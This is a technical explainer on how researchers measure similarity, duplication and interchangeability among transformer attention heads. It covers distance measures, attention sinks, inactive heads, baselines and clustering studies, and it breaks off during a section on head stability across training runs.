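# Measuring duplication and functional similarity among attention heads

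## What an attention head computes and when two heads count as the same

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that process a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, by repeatedly passing information between its positions. Each layer contains several attention heads, small units that run in parallel and each move information from some positions to others. In trained models, some heads look like copies of one another. Researchers measure how similar two heads are and test whether one could replace the other.

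The question goes back to two pruning experiments. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, deleted up to 20% of the heads of a translation model and 40% of those of the language model BERT without noticeable harm. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, deleted 38 of the 48 heads in the half of a translation model that processes the source sentence. With some further training, the model lost 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard score of translation quality. Deletion alone does not show whether the surviving heads did the same things as the deleted ones, or whether the deleted heads did nothing or mattered only for kinds of text outside the test set.

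### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model cuts its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers learned during training. Each vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a standard test case. Stacking these vectors, one row per token, gives a matrix $X$.

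Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and layers affect one another only through what they add to it. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

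### One head, step by step

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) represents each token's vector as a row and uses four weight matrices for each head. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, map a vector from the model's width $d$ to the head's much smaller width $d_h$, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. The fourth, $W_O$, maps the result back to width $d$.

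1. The head multiplies every token's vector by $W_Q$ to get a query and by $W_K$ to get a key.
2. For positions $i$ and $j$ it takes the dot product of the query at $i$ and the key at $j$ and divides by $\sqrt{d_h}$. The result is a score, which is high when query and key point the same way.
3. A softmax function turns the scores for position $i$ into weights. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. Scores of 2.08, 0 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. In a model that generates text, positions after $i$ get no weight. The full table of weights is the attention pattern, $A$.
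4. The head multiplies every token's vector by $W_V$ to get a value, and for each position $i$ averages the values using the weights in row $i$ of the pattern.
5. It multiplies this average by $W_O$, the output projection, which brings it back to width $d$. The result is the head output, and the model adds it to the residual stream.

The four matrices work only in pairs. Queries and keys meet in the product $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$, and values go straight into the output projection, so that $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$. Leaving out bias terms, and letting $X$ stand for the vectors after the normalisation that modern models apply before each layer, the head comes down to two formulas:

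$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X\,W_{QK}\,X^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad c = A\,X\,W_{OV}.$$

The QK matrix determines where the head takes information from, and the OV matrix determines what it moves (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*). Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record every attention pattern, then runs again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, each head's output is a linear function of its input, because the only nonlinear step in a head, the softmax, is on the QK side.

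The attention pattern is the easier half to study, because a researcher can plot it and look at it. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect the coordinates of a value vector to match anything a person can name. This probably explains why so many comparisons of heads begin with patterns.

### The layer as a sum

The usual description of multi-head attention joins the averaged values of all heads end to end and multiplies the long result by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that cutting this matrix into blocks, one per head, gives the same answer as running the heads separately and adding up their outputs. For a layer with $H$ heads,

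$$\mathrm{MHA}(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{H} c_i, \qquad c_i = A_i\,X\,W_{OV,i}.$$

An attention layer adds up its heads' outputs, so the order of the heads makes no difference, and switching a head off removes its term from the sum. Each head's output can also be compared with another's. But later layers apply nonlinear functions to the total, so two heads' effects on the model's predictions may not add up even though their outputs do.

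### Five senses of "the same"

Two heads can have *the same attention pattern* on a given text, exactly or nearly. Several distance formulas measure how close the two patterns are. The comparison covers only the texts run through the model, and it ignores $W_{OV}$.

Two heads can have *the same weights up to a change of coordinates*. Comparing weights entry by entry is misleading, because many settings of the four matrices give the same head. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which multiplying a head's query weights by a positive number and dividing its key weights by the same number leaves every score unchanged. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, give the general version, with an invertible matrix in place of the number. The products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ stay the same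 under all such changes, so *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) treats them as the canonical description of a head. Some position encodings allow fewer of these changes on the query-key side. Comparing weights requires no text, which Yamagiwa and colleagues consider an advantage because findings from chosen sentences depend on which sentences are chosen.

Two heads can have *the same output*, $c_i \approx c_j$, on given texts. The output depends on both where a head attends and what information it moves, and different combinations of the two can produce the same output. For example, if a word occurs twice and both copies carry the same vector, a head that attends to the first copy and a head that attends to the second may write exactly the same thing.

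Two heads can have *the same effect when removed*. Testing this requires an intervention called ablation, which means switching a head off, or fixing its output at a constant, and seeing what changes. Michel and colleagues multiplied each head's output by 1 to keep it or 0 to remove it. A common variant inserts the head's average output instead of zero. According to Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, this lowers the risk of pushing the model into a state that never arises in normal use. Equal removal effects are rather weak evidence that two heads do the same thing. In the translation model that Michel and colleagues studied, only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder changed the score by a statistically significant amount when removed alone, and half of those improved it. Removing any one of the other 88 had no detectable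 effect, but that is little reason to conclude that they all do the same job.

Finally, two heads can be *interchangeable*, meaning that when one is switched off and the other replaces it, perhaps with its output scaled up, the model's predictions barely change. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar test and finds that whether one head can replace another varies with the input, and that a head can sometimes replace another that cannot replace it.

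If two heads in the same layer have equal QK and OV matrices, they have equal attention patterns and outputs on every text. If their outputs are equal on a text, the heads are interchangeable on that text, because removing one and doubling the other leaves the sum unchanged. Removing either head also has the same effect, because it subtracts the same vector. These implications can fail for heads in different layers, which receive different inputs, and the layers between them are affected by the earlier head but not the later one.

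An equal pattern guarantees none of the rest.

### A small example

In a toy model, each vector has two numbers, and a text of three tokens has the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). Two heads share their query, key and value weights. At the third position, both have the attention weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 from the softmax example. Their value weights select the first number of each vector, so the values are 1, 0 and 0, and the weighted average is 0.8.

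Only the output projections differ. One head, call it Left, writes its 0.8 into the first coordinate of the residual stream, and the other, Right, writes it into the second:

| | Vector added at the third position |
|---|---|
| Left and Right together | (0.8, 0.8) |
| Left removed | (0, 0.8) |
| Left removed, Right multiplied by $\alpha$ | (0, 0.8$\alpha$) |

Left and Right have identical attention patterns on every text, but no choice of $\alpha$ recovers the first coordinate. Right therefore cannot replace Left if a later layer depends on that coordinate.

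Two heads with identical attention patterns can also be fully interchangeable. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* notes that any head splits exactly into two heads with the same QK matrix, one with $\alpha W_{OV}$ and the other with $(1-\alpha)W_{OV}$. If $\alpha = 1/2$, either head can replace the other perfectly once its output is doubled. Identical patterns therefore don't determine how interchangeable two heads are.

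Pairs like Left and Right can be useful in a trained model because each head can move only a limited amount of information. A head in GPT-2 small can carry only 64 numbers from one position to another, out of the 768 in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues call this a bottleneck and remark that a model will sometimes use an additional head for the same pattern. Two heads that attend to the same place with different OV matrices can bring back up to 128 numbers from it. They look like duplicates on an attention plot, even though they can carry different information.

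### Why it matters

Interpretability researchers often explain a behaviour by naming the heads responsible for it, but the explanation is incomplete if other heads would produce the same behaviour when those heads are removed. In the best-known case, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three heads help to write the correct name into the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the margin between the logits of the right and the wrong name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads that do little in the intact model compensate for them.

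Gong and colleagues also prove that information about single heads in the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant head, both of which have an ablation effect of zero. Reading the weights does not remove the ambiguity either. Elhage and colleagues observe that a head may have a weight of zero for some token because another head already attends to that token and plays the same role.

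The other reason is cost. Michel and colleagues cut half the heads out of BERT and measured up to 17.5% faster processing when the model handled many examples at once. How much one can save, and by what means, depends on the sense in which heads are the same. If two heads in a layer have exactly the same pattern $A$, their joint output is

$$c_1 + c_2 = A\,X\,(W_{OV,1} + W_{OV,2}),$$

so the model could compute $A$ once for both, even in the case of Left and Right. It could not, in general, drop one of the heads, because the sum of the two OV matrices may carry more than a single head of the same width can hold. Dropping a head outright calls for interchangeability, or for a head that was contributing nothing. A theoretical study, *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), describes a setting where the surplus is easy to count: with $H$ heads and $F$ hidden features to detect, close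 to $H - F$ heads can go, leaving about one per feature. Nobody has such a list of features for a real language model.

The word "redundant" tends to blur these distinctions. When Michel and colleagues call a head redundant given the rest of the model, they mean that the model performs comparably without it, not that it resembles another head. Similarity can also be a poor predictor of whether one head can replace another. In a vision transformer, Chen and colleagues ranked candidate substitutes by how closely their attention patterns matched that of the missing head. The ranking had a correlation of 0.0175 with how well the substitutes worked, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This result from a single model may not hold for all transformers, but it shows that interchangeability needs to be tested by intervening on the model rather than assumed from a similarity score.

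## Measuring the distance between two attention patterns

Each row of an attention pattern is a probability distribution over tokens, so researchers compare heads with standard measures for comparing distributions. These work well for a single pair of rows, but comparing heads is harder because trained heads have much in common even when their functions differ. Many put most of their attention on the same one or two tokens, many attend more to nearby tokens, and in a model that generates text, none can attend to later positions.

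### Four measures

Let $p$ and $q$ be the rows of two heads for the same token of the same text, with $p_j$ the weight that the first head gives to token $j$. *Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j |p_j-q_j|.$$

The total variation distance between two heads' attention rows is the share of attention that would have to move to turn one row into the other. It is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows with no overlap.

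*Jensen-Shannon divergence* builds on the KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)=\sum_j p_j\log(p_j/m_j)$, which measures how far $p$ is from $m$. KL becomes infinite if $p$ gives weight to a token that $m$ ignores. Jensen-Shannon avoids this by comparing each row with the average of the two, $m=(p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m).$$

With natural logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 to $\log 2$, about 0.69. Some papers, such as *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?* (2021), take its square root, which obeys the triangle inequality as a distance should. A divergence of 0.01 is a distance of 0.1, so it matters which version a paper reports.

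Total variation counts all moved attention equally, while Jensen-Shannon divergence counts it more heavily when it moves to a token that had little before. Going from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) and from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1) both give a total variation of 0.1, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.005 for the first change and 0.036 for the second.

*Cosine similarity* treats the rows as arrows and measures the angle between them:

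$$\cos(p,q)=\frac{\sum_j p_jq_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j q_j^2}}.$$

*Cosine similarity* multiplies the two rows' weights together, so the largest weights dominate. *Pearson correlation* is the same formula after subtracting each row's mean. It gives a high score to rows that rise and fall together, even if one is much more concentrated. The rows (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) have a correlation of exactly 1, although 40% of the attention would have to move to turn one into the other.

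### Averaging over rows and texts

A pattern has one row per token, and a study uses many texts, so the distances between rows have to be combined. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, summed the Jensen-Shannon divergence over every token in 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Bian, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Attention Redundancy*, averaged over the tokens of each sentence and then over 1,000 sentences, which gives a short sentence as much weight as a long one.

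Another option is to flatten each pattern into one list of numbers and compute a single cosine or correlation. This gives focused rows more influence than diffuse ones, because a row that puts all its attention on one token has a squared length of 1, compared with 0.01 for a row that spreads it evenly over 100 tokens.

Averaging each head's patterns across texts before comparing them can hide disagreement completely. Suppose one head attends to the second token in half the texts and to the third in the other half, and another head does the reverse. Their average patterns are identical, but they never attend to the same token in the same text. Averaging over unrelated texts also mixes different words at each position, so the result mostly preserves attention that depends on position.

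Bian and colleagues compared row-by-row measures with three that use the whole table, including distance correlation, which detects nonlinear dependence. Within each group, the measures largely agreed about which heads in BERT were close, but the two groups could disagree. The researchers also trained BERT-style models with different amounts of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Between dropout rates of about 0.2 and 0.7, more dropout made heads less similar by Jensen-Shannon distance but more similar by distance correlation. Whether a training choice appears to make heads "more redundant" can therefore depend on the measure.

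### The effect of an attention sink

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much attention although it carries little relevant content. Suppose the first of three tokens is a sink, and the attention weights are (0.9, 0.1, 0) for head A and (0.9, 0, 0.1) for head B. One can compare these full rows, or drop the sink and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, which gives (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B.

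| | Sink kept | Sink dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.99 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.98 | −1 |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Its square root | 0.26 | 0.83 |

With the sink, the heads look like near-duplicates. Without it, they have nothing in common.

If both heads give the sink a weight $s$, total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence on the full rows are $(1-s)$ times their values on the rescaled rows. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) prove limits for the general case in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*. If two heads both give the sink at least 0.8, their cosine similarity is above 0.94 and their Jensen-Shannon divergence is below 0.14, however they distribute the rest. A cosine of 0.95 between two such heads is therefore close to the lowest possible value. The average sink weight in Llama-3.2-1B, a small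 language model from Meta, is 0.84.

A sink can also change which heads look closest. Papamichalis and Ruane give the example of $p$ = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), $q$ = (0.70, 0.24, 0.06) and $r$ = (0.90, 0.02, 0.08), where the first entry is the sink. On the full rows, $p$ is closer to $r$ by cosine and Jensen-Shannon divergence. After dropping the sink, $p$ and $q$ are identical, since both split the remainder 4 to 1, and $r$ has the opposite preference. In ten pretrained models, they drew 50,000 triples of heads per model and tested which of two heads was closer to a third. Dropping the sink reversed 17–47% of the results, depending on the model and measure. At the upper end, keeping and dropping the sink give the same result only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Papers rarely report which convention they used.

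Dropping the sink is not always right, because its weight carries information too. Sink tokens tend to have value vectors close to zero, so attention to them adds almost nothing to the output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows what follows. If $\tilde p$ is the rescaled row without the sink and $v_j$ the value vector of token $j$, then

$$\sum_j p_j v_j \approx (1-s)\sum_{j\neq \mathrm{sink}} \tilde p_j v_j.$$

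The factor $(1-s)$ sets the strength of a head's output, and $\tilde p$ determines what the head mixes together. Heads A and B have the same small $(1-s)$, but one passes on the second token and the other the third. Heads $p$ and $q$ pass on the same mixture, but $q$ does so three times as strongly.

Clark and colleagues had seen signs of this in BERT, where over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to a separator token that marks the end of a passage. One head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs, and on words that are not nouns it mostly attends to the separator. From layer 5 on, small changes in attention to the separator had little effect on BERT's predictions. Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply. If so, two heads with quite different functions would have matching rows on every word where neither function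 applies.

It seems best to report the two quantities separately. Papamichalis and Ruane do this with the Aitchison distance, which compares the logarithms of ratios between weights. Its square is exactly the sum of a sink term and a content term:

$$d(p,q)^2 = d_{\text{content}}(p,q)^2 + \big(b(p)-b(q)\big)^2,$$

where $b$ is a scaled logarithm of the ratio between the sink's weight and the geometric mean of the others. In their example, the whole distance between $p$ and $q$ comes from the sink and the whole distance between $p$ and $r$ from the content. One objection is that logarithms can make much of differences between tiny weights that hardly affect the output, and weights of exactly zero, as in heads A and B, need a small positive replacement. The researchers checked and found that weights below one in a million accounted for at most 4.6% of the squared content distance. Most of the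 benefit came from removing the sink in any case. Jensen-Shannon divergence on the rescaled rows ranked pairs of heads in nearly the same order, though it picked a different nearest neighbour for 13–27% of heads.

Whether it is better to keep or drop the sink also depends on the model. Papamichalis and Ruane deleted the 20% of heads with the closest neighbours and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In Llama-3.2-1B, choosing heads by Jensen-Shannon divergence raised perplexity from 15 to about 2,100 with the sink included, but only to about 70 when the sink was dropped first. Two random deletions gave 187 and 296. In GPT-2 small, keeping the sink gave the better result, with perplexity rising from 44 to 75, compared with 106 when it was dropped.

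### Inactive heads

A head that attends almost entirely to a sink token with a near-zero value vector outputs almost nothing. A model with many such heads will have many similar attention patterns, but these heads are not copies of one useful function. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (ICLR 2026), Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked how common inactive heads are and whether attention patterns reveal them.

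The researchers tested 12 scores on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. Two scores use only the attention pattern: the average weight on the first token, and the average entropy of the rows, which is low when attention is concentrated. Two measure the norm (length) of the value vectors, one for the first token and one averaged over all tokens. Two measure the norm of the head's output, one at the last token and one on average. The other six are the same scores divided by the average for the head's layer. For each input, the researchers zeroed the output of every head whose score passed a chosen threshold, then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. As a control, they also zeroed heads at random.

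On average, 12.18% of heads could be switched off while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original when heads were chosen using whichever of 11 other scores worked best for each model. First-token weight alone found only 4.61%. The higher figure is probably slightly inflated because the best score was picked using the same questions. But the gap is large in some models, such as OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, where it was 19.54% against 1.46%, partly because OLMo-2 models often use a second attention sink further along in the text.

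Norm-based scores were the most reliable. Average output norm relative to the layer ranked first in 8 of the 14 models and in the top three in 13. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured this norm before the output projection, but measuring it afterwards gave similar results in the three models they checked. The advantage makes sense because a head can produce a small output in several ways. For instance, its attention pattern may look active because it attends to many tokens, but its output will be small if those tokens all have small values.

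First-token weight was still the best score in three of the 14 models. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that ablating heads with high first-token scores one at a time has little effect on MMLU accuracy, especially in deeper layers. This is a weaker test than removing many heads together, since other heads may compensate for the loss of one.

Inactivity also depends on the text. The same procedure classified 21% of heads as inactive on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and 14% on WinoGrande, which tests what pronouns refer to. Comparisons of attention patterns should therefore include output norms measured on the same texts. Otherwise, a high or low similarity may be unimportant because the heads are inactive.

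### Masks, positions and short prompts

Causal masking, which stops a head from attending to later tokens, forces some agreement between any two heads. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head's attention pattern has the same first row. Later tokens can attend to more positions, but all heads still have zeros wherever the mask applies.

In a text of four tokens, a head that always attends to the current token and one that always attends to the previous token disagree in every row except the first, where both can only attend to the first token. The correlation between their flattened patterns is 0 over all 16 entries, −0.25 without the six masked entries, and −0.5 without the first row as well. Cosine similarity ignores the shared zeros, but including the first row still raises it from 0 to 0.25.

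*SlimKV* (2026), a paper on compressing a model's stored keys and values, compares averaged attention patterns by computing their correlation only over the entries that the mask allows. This removes the shared zeros but not the effect of row length. Early rows divide the same total among fewer tokens, so their weights are large in every head. If two heads have rows drawn independently at random, with every division of attention equally likely, the expected covariance over the allowed entries is exactly half the expected variance. Unrelated heads would then have a flattened correlation of around 0.5. Computing correlations row by row avoids this. Papamichalis and Ruane instead keep only the attention from later tokens to the first 64, so that every row covers the same tokens.

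Positional patterns have a similar effect. Clark and colleagues found four heads in BERT that put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five that put more than half on the next. Two previous-token heads will match on almost any text. To see how much of a similarity comes from position, *SlimKV* sums attention by distance between tokens and, separately, by the position attended to, then compares the two resulting profiles with Jensen-Shannon divergence.

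Short prompts make these problems worse, so two heads that look identical on a one-line prompt may differ on a page of text. The forced first row makes up a tenth of the pattern's rows on a ten-token prompt, but only a thousandth on a thousand-token prompt. Sinks also tend to be stronger when a head has few other tokens to attend to. As Sandoval-Segura and colleagues lengthened three texts, fewer and fewer heads in an OLMo-2 model passed the threshold for first-token weight.

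### Nearest match or whole layer

We can use the distances between pairs of heads to check whether a particular head has a close counterpart, or whether two layers are similar overall. Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) did both for the language models BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*.

Their nearest-match score takes each head in one layer, finds the most similar head in the other, and averages the results. For a layer $l$ with $H$ heads,

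$$S(l,l')=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k\in l}\;\max_{k'\in l'}\;\mathrm{sim}(k,k').$$

The score depends on direction, because several heads may share the same match. Suppose one layer has three copies of head P and one of head Q, and another has P, Q and two unrelated heads. Every head in the first layer has a perfect match in the second, but only half the heads in the second have one in the first. Taking a maximum also raises the score by chance, and this effect grows with the number of candidates. A comparison within one layer must exclude each head from its own candidates.

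For the whole-layer comparison, Wu and colleagues build a table with one column per head and one row per pair of words, filled with attention weights. If $X$ and $Y$ are these tables for two layers, with each column's mean subtracted, their centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|^2}{\|X^\top X\|\;\|Y^\top Y\|},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and does not require heads to match one to one. They also used SVCCA, which reduces each table to its main directions of variation and measures how well combinations of one set correlate with combinations of the other. If one layer has a head for each of two patterns, and another has two heads that mix those patterns in different proportions, SVCCA can score the layers as the same even though no head has an exact counterpart.

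Wu and colleagues found that different models scored as more similar under nearest-match Jensen-Shannon than under CKA. They conclude that different models contain some pairs of heads that behave alike, although their full sets of heads differ. Nearest match is more useful for finding duplicates because it identifies the pair, while a high whole-layer score cannot show which head, if any, has a copy.

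### Which baselines a similarity claim needs

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, in *Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers*, describe attention scores as considerably redundant across heads and layers. Whether a similarity is considerable depends on how similar heads would score if they didn't share a function, and four comparisons help establish this baseline.

*Uniform attention* gives every allowed token the same weight. Two diffuse heads will both be close to uniform attention, and therefore close to each other. If each head is about as close to uniform attention as it is to the other head, their similarity shows only that both are diffuse.

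*Position-only patterns* replace each head's weights with its average weight at each token distance. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) sorts BERT's heads into categories using distance features alone, and the categories match those of an earlier study well, so position can account for much of what makes patterns look alike. Clark and colleagues compared BERT's heads with baselines that always choose the word at a fixed distance. The best head for linking nouns to the nouns that modify them was right 70.4% of the time, but always choosing the next word was right 70.2% of the time. For linking direct objects to their verbs, the best head reached 86.8% and the best fixed distance only 40.0%.

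*Randomly initialised heads* show what the architecture produces before training. Their queries and keys usually give scores close to zero, and the softmax turns these into nearly uniform weights, so untrained heads can look more alike than trained ones. Wu and colleagues found a related effect in the models' word vectors, though not in attention: untrained models of the same family were more similar to one another than to those of another family. For nearest-match scores, the random layers need as many heads as the real ones so that both comparisons have the same number of candidates.

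*Shuffled pairs* compare one head's pattern on a text with the other head's pattern on a different text of the same length. This preserves the mask, the positional tendencies and any sink at a fixed position, and removes only the shared words. If two heads are no more similar on the same text than on different ones, the comparison gives no evidence that they respond to the words in the same way. An experiment by Bian and colleagues suggests that this control matters. When they fed BERT random sequences of tokens, the distances between all 144 heads correlated highly with those from real sentences. They suspect the cause is the special tokens that BERT adds to every input, which can dominate a head's attention regardless of the text.

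## Which heads look alike: clusters of similar attention patterns

BERT-base, the version of BERT used in many of these studies, has 12 layers of 12 heads. Its 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, too many to inspect one by one, so researchers group the heads by their pairwise distances. The groups can show, for example, whether similar heads tend to sit in the same layer. They are less reliable for counting duplicates, because the number of groups usually depends on a setting the researcher picks.

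### From distances to groups

*Multidimensional scaling* turns the table into a map. It gives each head $i$ a point $x_i$ in the plane and moves the points until the distances between them match the distances $d_{ij}$ in the table as closely as possible, for instance by minimising

$$\sum_{i<j}\big(d_{ij}-\|x_i-x_j\|\big)^2.$$

A two-dimensional map can rarely reproduce the distances between heads exactly. Three heads that are equally far apart can be drawn at the corners of an equilateral triangle, but four points in a plane cannot all be equally far apart. A map of 144 heads therefore distorts many distances, and two neighbouring points may belong to heads that are not especially similar. *t-SNE*, another common method, concentrates on keeping close neighbours together, so the gaps between its clusters are a poor measure of how much the clusters differ.

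*Hierarchical clustering* starts with each head in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. With average linkage, the distance between two groups is the average distance between a head in one and a head in the other, taken over all such pairs. Merging stops when the closest remaining groups are further apart than a chosen cut-off.

Suppose heads A and B have a correlation of 0.9, B and C of 0.7, A and C of 0.5, and head D has a correlation of 0.2 with each of the others. If the distance is 1 minus the correlation, average linkage gives these results:

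| Cut-off | Groups | Apparent duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A / B / C / D | 0 |
| 0.2 | A, B / C / D | 1 |
| 0.5 | A, B, C / D | 2 |
| 0.9 | A, B, C, D | 3 |

The heads are the same in every row, but the number of duplicates ranges from zero to three. The linkage rule also affects the distance at which heads join a cluster. C joins A and B at 0.4 under average linkage, 0.3 if the rule uses the closest pair, and 0.5 if it uses the most distant pair.

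*K-means* takes a list of numbers for each head and a number of groups, $k$. It places $k$ centres, then repeatedly assigns each head to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its heads, until the assignments stop changing. It returns $k$ groups even if the heads form one continuous cloud, and the groups can be very uneven. In *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), k-means with $k=3$ put about 100 heads of the protein language model ESM-3 in one cluster and seven in another. A cluster that large is a broad category, and its members may not be near-copies. *Spectral clustering* also takes $k$. It treats similarities as links between heads and cuts the network where the links are weak, while avoiding very unequal groups.

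Statistical scores can help to choose $k$, but they measure how well separated the groups are, which is a different question from whether their members are duplicates. The silhouette score of a head is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. A head alone in its group scores 0 by convention. In the example above, the average score is 0.37 for three groups and 0.47 for two. The score favours putting A and C together, although their correlation is only 0.5.

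### Layers and types in BERT

Clark and colleagues applied multidimensional scaling to the Jensen-Shannon divergences between BERT's heads. Several clusters matched behaviours they had already identified. Heads from the same layer were often fairly close together, which the researchers found a little surprising because encouraging heads to behave differently can improve translation models.

Special tokens and punctuation probably explain part of why heads of similar depth sit near one another on the map. Clark and colleagues report that early heads in BERT attend heavily to the token that opens every input, middle heads to the separator, and late heads to full stops and commas. Such shared targets would draw heads together however they distribute the rest of their attention.

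The researchers suggested another possible cause, attention dropout, which randomly sets some attention weights to zero during training. Because any single weight may be dropped, a model might benefit from having several heads that attend to the same place. But in the dropout experiments by Bian and colleagues, the effect on similarity depended on the measure, and dropout in the layers that combine the heads' outputs mattered more than dropout in the attention mechanism. Attention dropout therefore seems to be at most a partial explanation.

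Bian and colleagues also computed the full 144 by 144 table with seven different measures. The measures that compare patterns row by row grouped the layers into 1–4, 5–10 and 11–12, with layers 5–12 also forming a larger cluster. The measures that compare whole patterns at once divided the layers less clearly and placed the middle ten close together. Under these measures, heads in the same layer were also strongly similar, especially in the first and last layers.

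For any one measure, the table was very stable. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT (trained it further) to judge whether English sentences are grammatical, its entries changed by only 0.035 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tables for eight language tasks correlated highly with one another, somewhat more so for tasks of the same kind.

This stability suggested a way to choose heads for deletion before knowing the task. To remove a share $p$ of the 144 heads, Bian and colleagues used spectral clustering to sort them into $144(1-p)$ clusters, rounded up, then kept one representative of each cluster and deleted the rest. The choice of $p$ therefore determines how many heads count as duplicates. Using the same table, the method produces 137 clusters and deletes 7 heads when $p$ is 5%, and produces 22 clusters and deletes 122 heads when $p$ is 85%.

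After fine-tuning, models with 85% of their heads removed lost less than 5% of their performance on four of the eight tasks. On two others, only about 75% of the heads could be removed without exceeding that loss, and results on the remaining two were erratic. The compression is impressive, but it is weak evidence that the deleted heads were copies, because the remaining heads could learn some of the missing work during fine-tuning. The researchers also compared the pruned models with the intact one, not with models missing the same number of randomly chosen heads, so it is unclear how much the clusters helped.

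*How Far Does BERT Look At* grouped heads by features instead of pairwise distances. It described each of the 384 heads in BERT-large with 21 numbers. Sixteen measure attention to tokens at increasing distances, one to the current token, and four to commas, full stops and BERT's two special tokens. The researchers averaged these features over 1,000 passages from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and ran k-means with $k=4$.

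The researchers chose four clusters because a t-SNE map seemed to show four. They also fitted the clusters ten times on random halves of the data, and 94–96% of heads received the same assignment every time. Three and five clusters were also stable, so stability alone does not settle how many types of head there are. The researchers rejected those two options because they could not interpret the groups.

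The researchers then removed each type from the model, or replaced its attention patterns with uniform attention, without further training. The intact model answered 82.9% of the questions correctly.

| Type | Main targets of attention | Share of heads | Accuracy when removed | Accuracy with uniform attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Distant tokens | About a quarter | 79.9% | 74.7% |
| Diagonal | Nearby tokens | About a quarter | 4.6% | 1.3% |
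| Dense and vertical | Distant and special tokens | About a third | 73.3% | 9.1% |
| Vertical | Special tokens | About an eighth | 81.4% | 53.2% |

The vertical heads show why a group can be dispensable even if its heads are not duplicates. Removing them lowers performance by 1.4 percentage points, but making their attention uniform lowers it by almost 30. A likely reason is that attention to special tokens keeps their outputs small, while uniform attention makes them add an average of the whole text to the residual stream. The diagonal heads are essential as a group, but removing about a hundred of them at once does not show whether one could replace another.

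### Early, middle and late layers

A cluster found in one trained model may be an accident of that training run. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-style models in 26 configurations, ranging from two layers and 7 million parameters to the 12-layer design of GPT-2 small. They trained each configuration 50 times from different random starting weights, except the 12-layer models, which they trained five times.

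Their stability score is a nearest-match score computed across runs. For head $h$ in run $m$, with $N$ runs in total,

$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\;\max_{h'}\;\bar{s}(h,h'),$$

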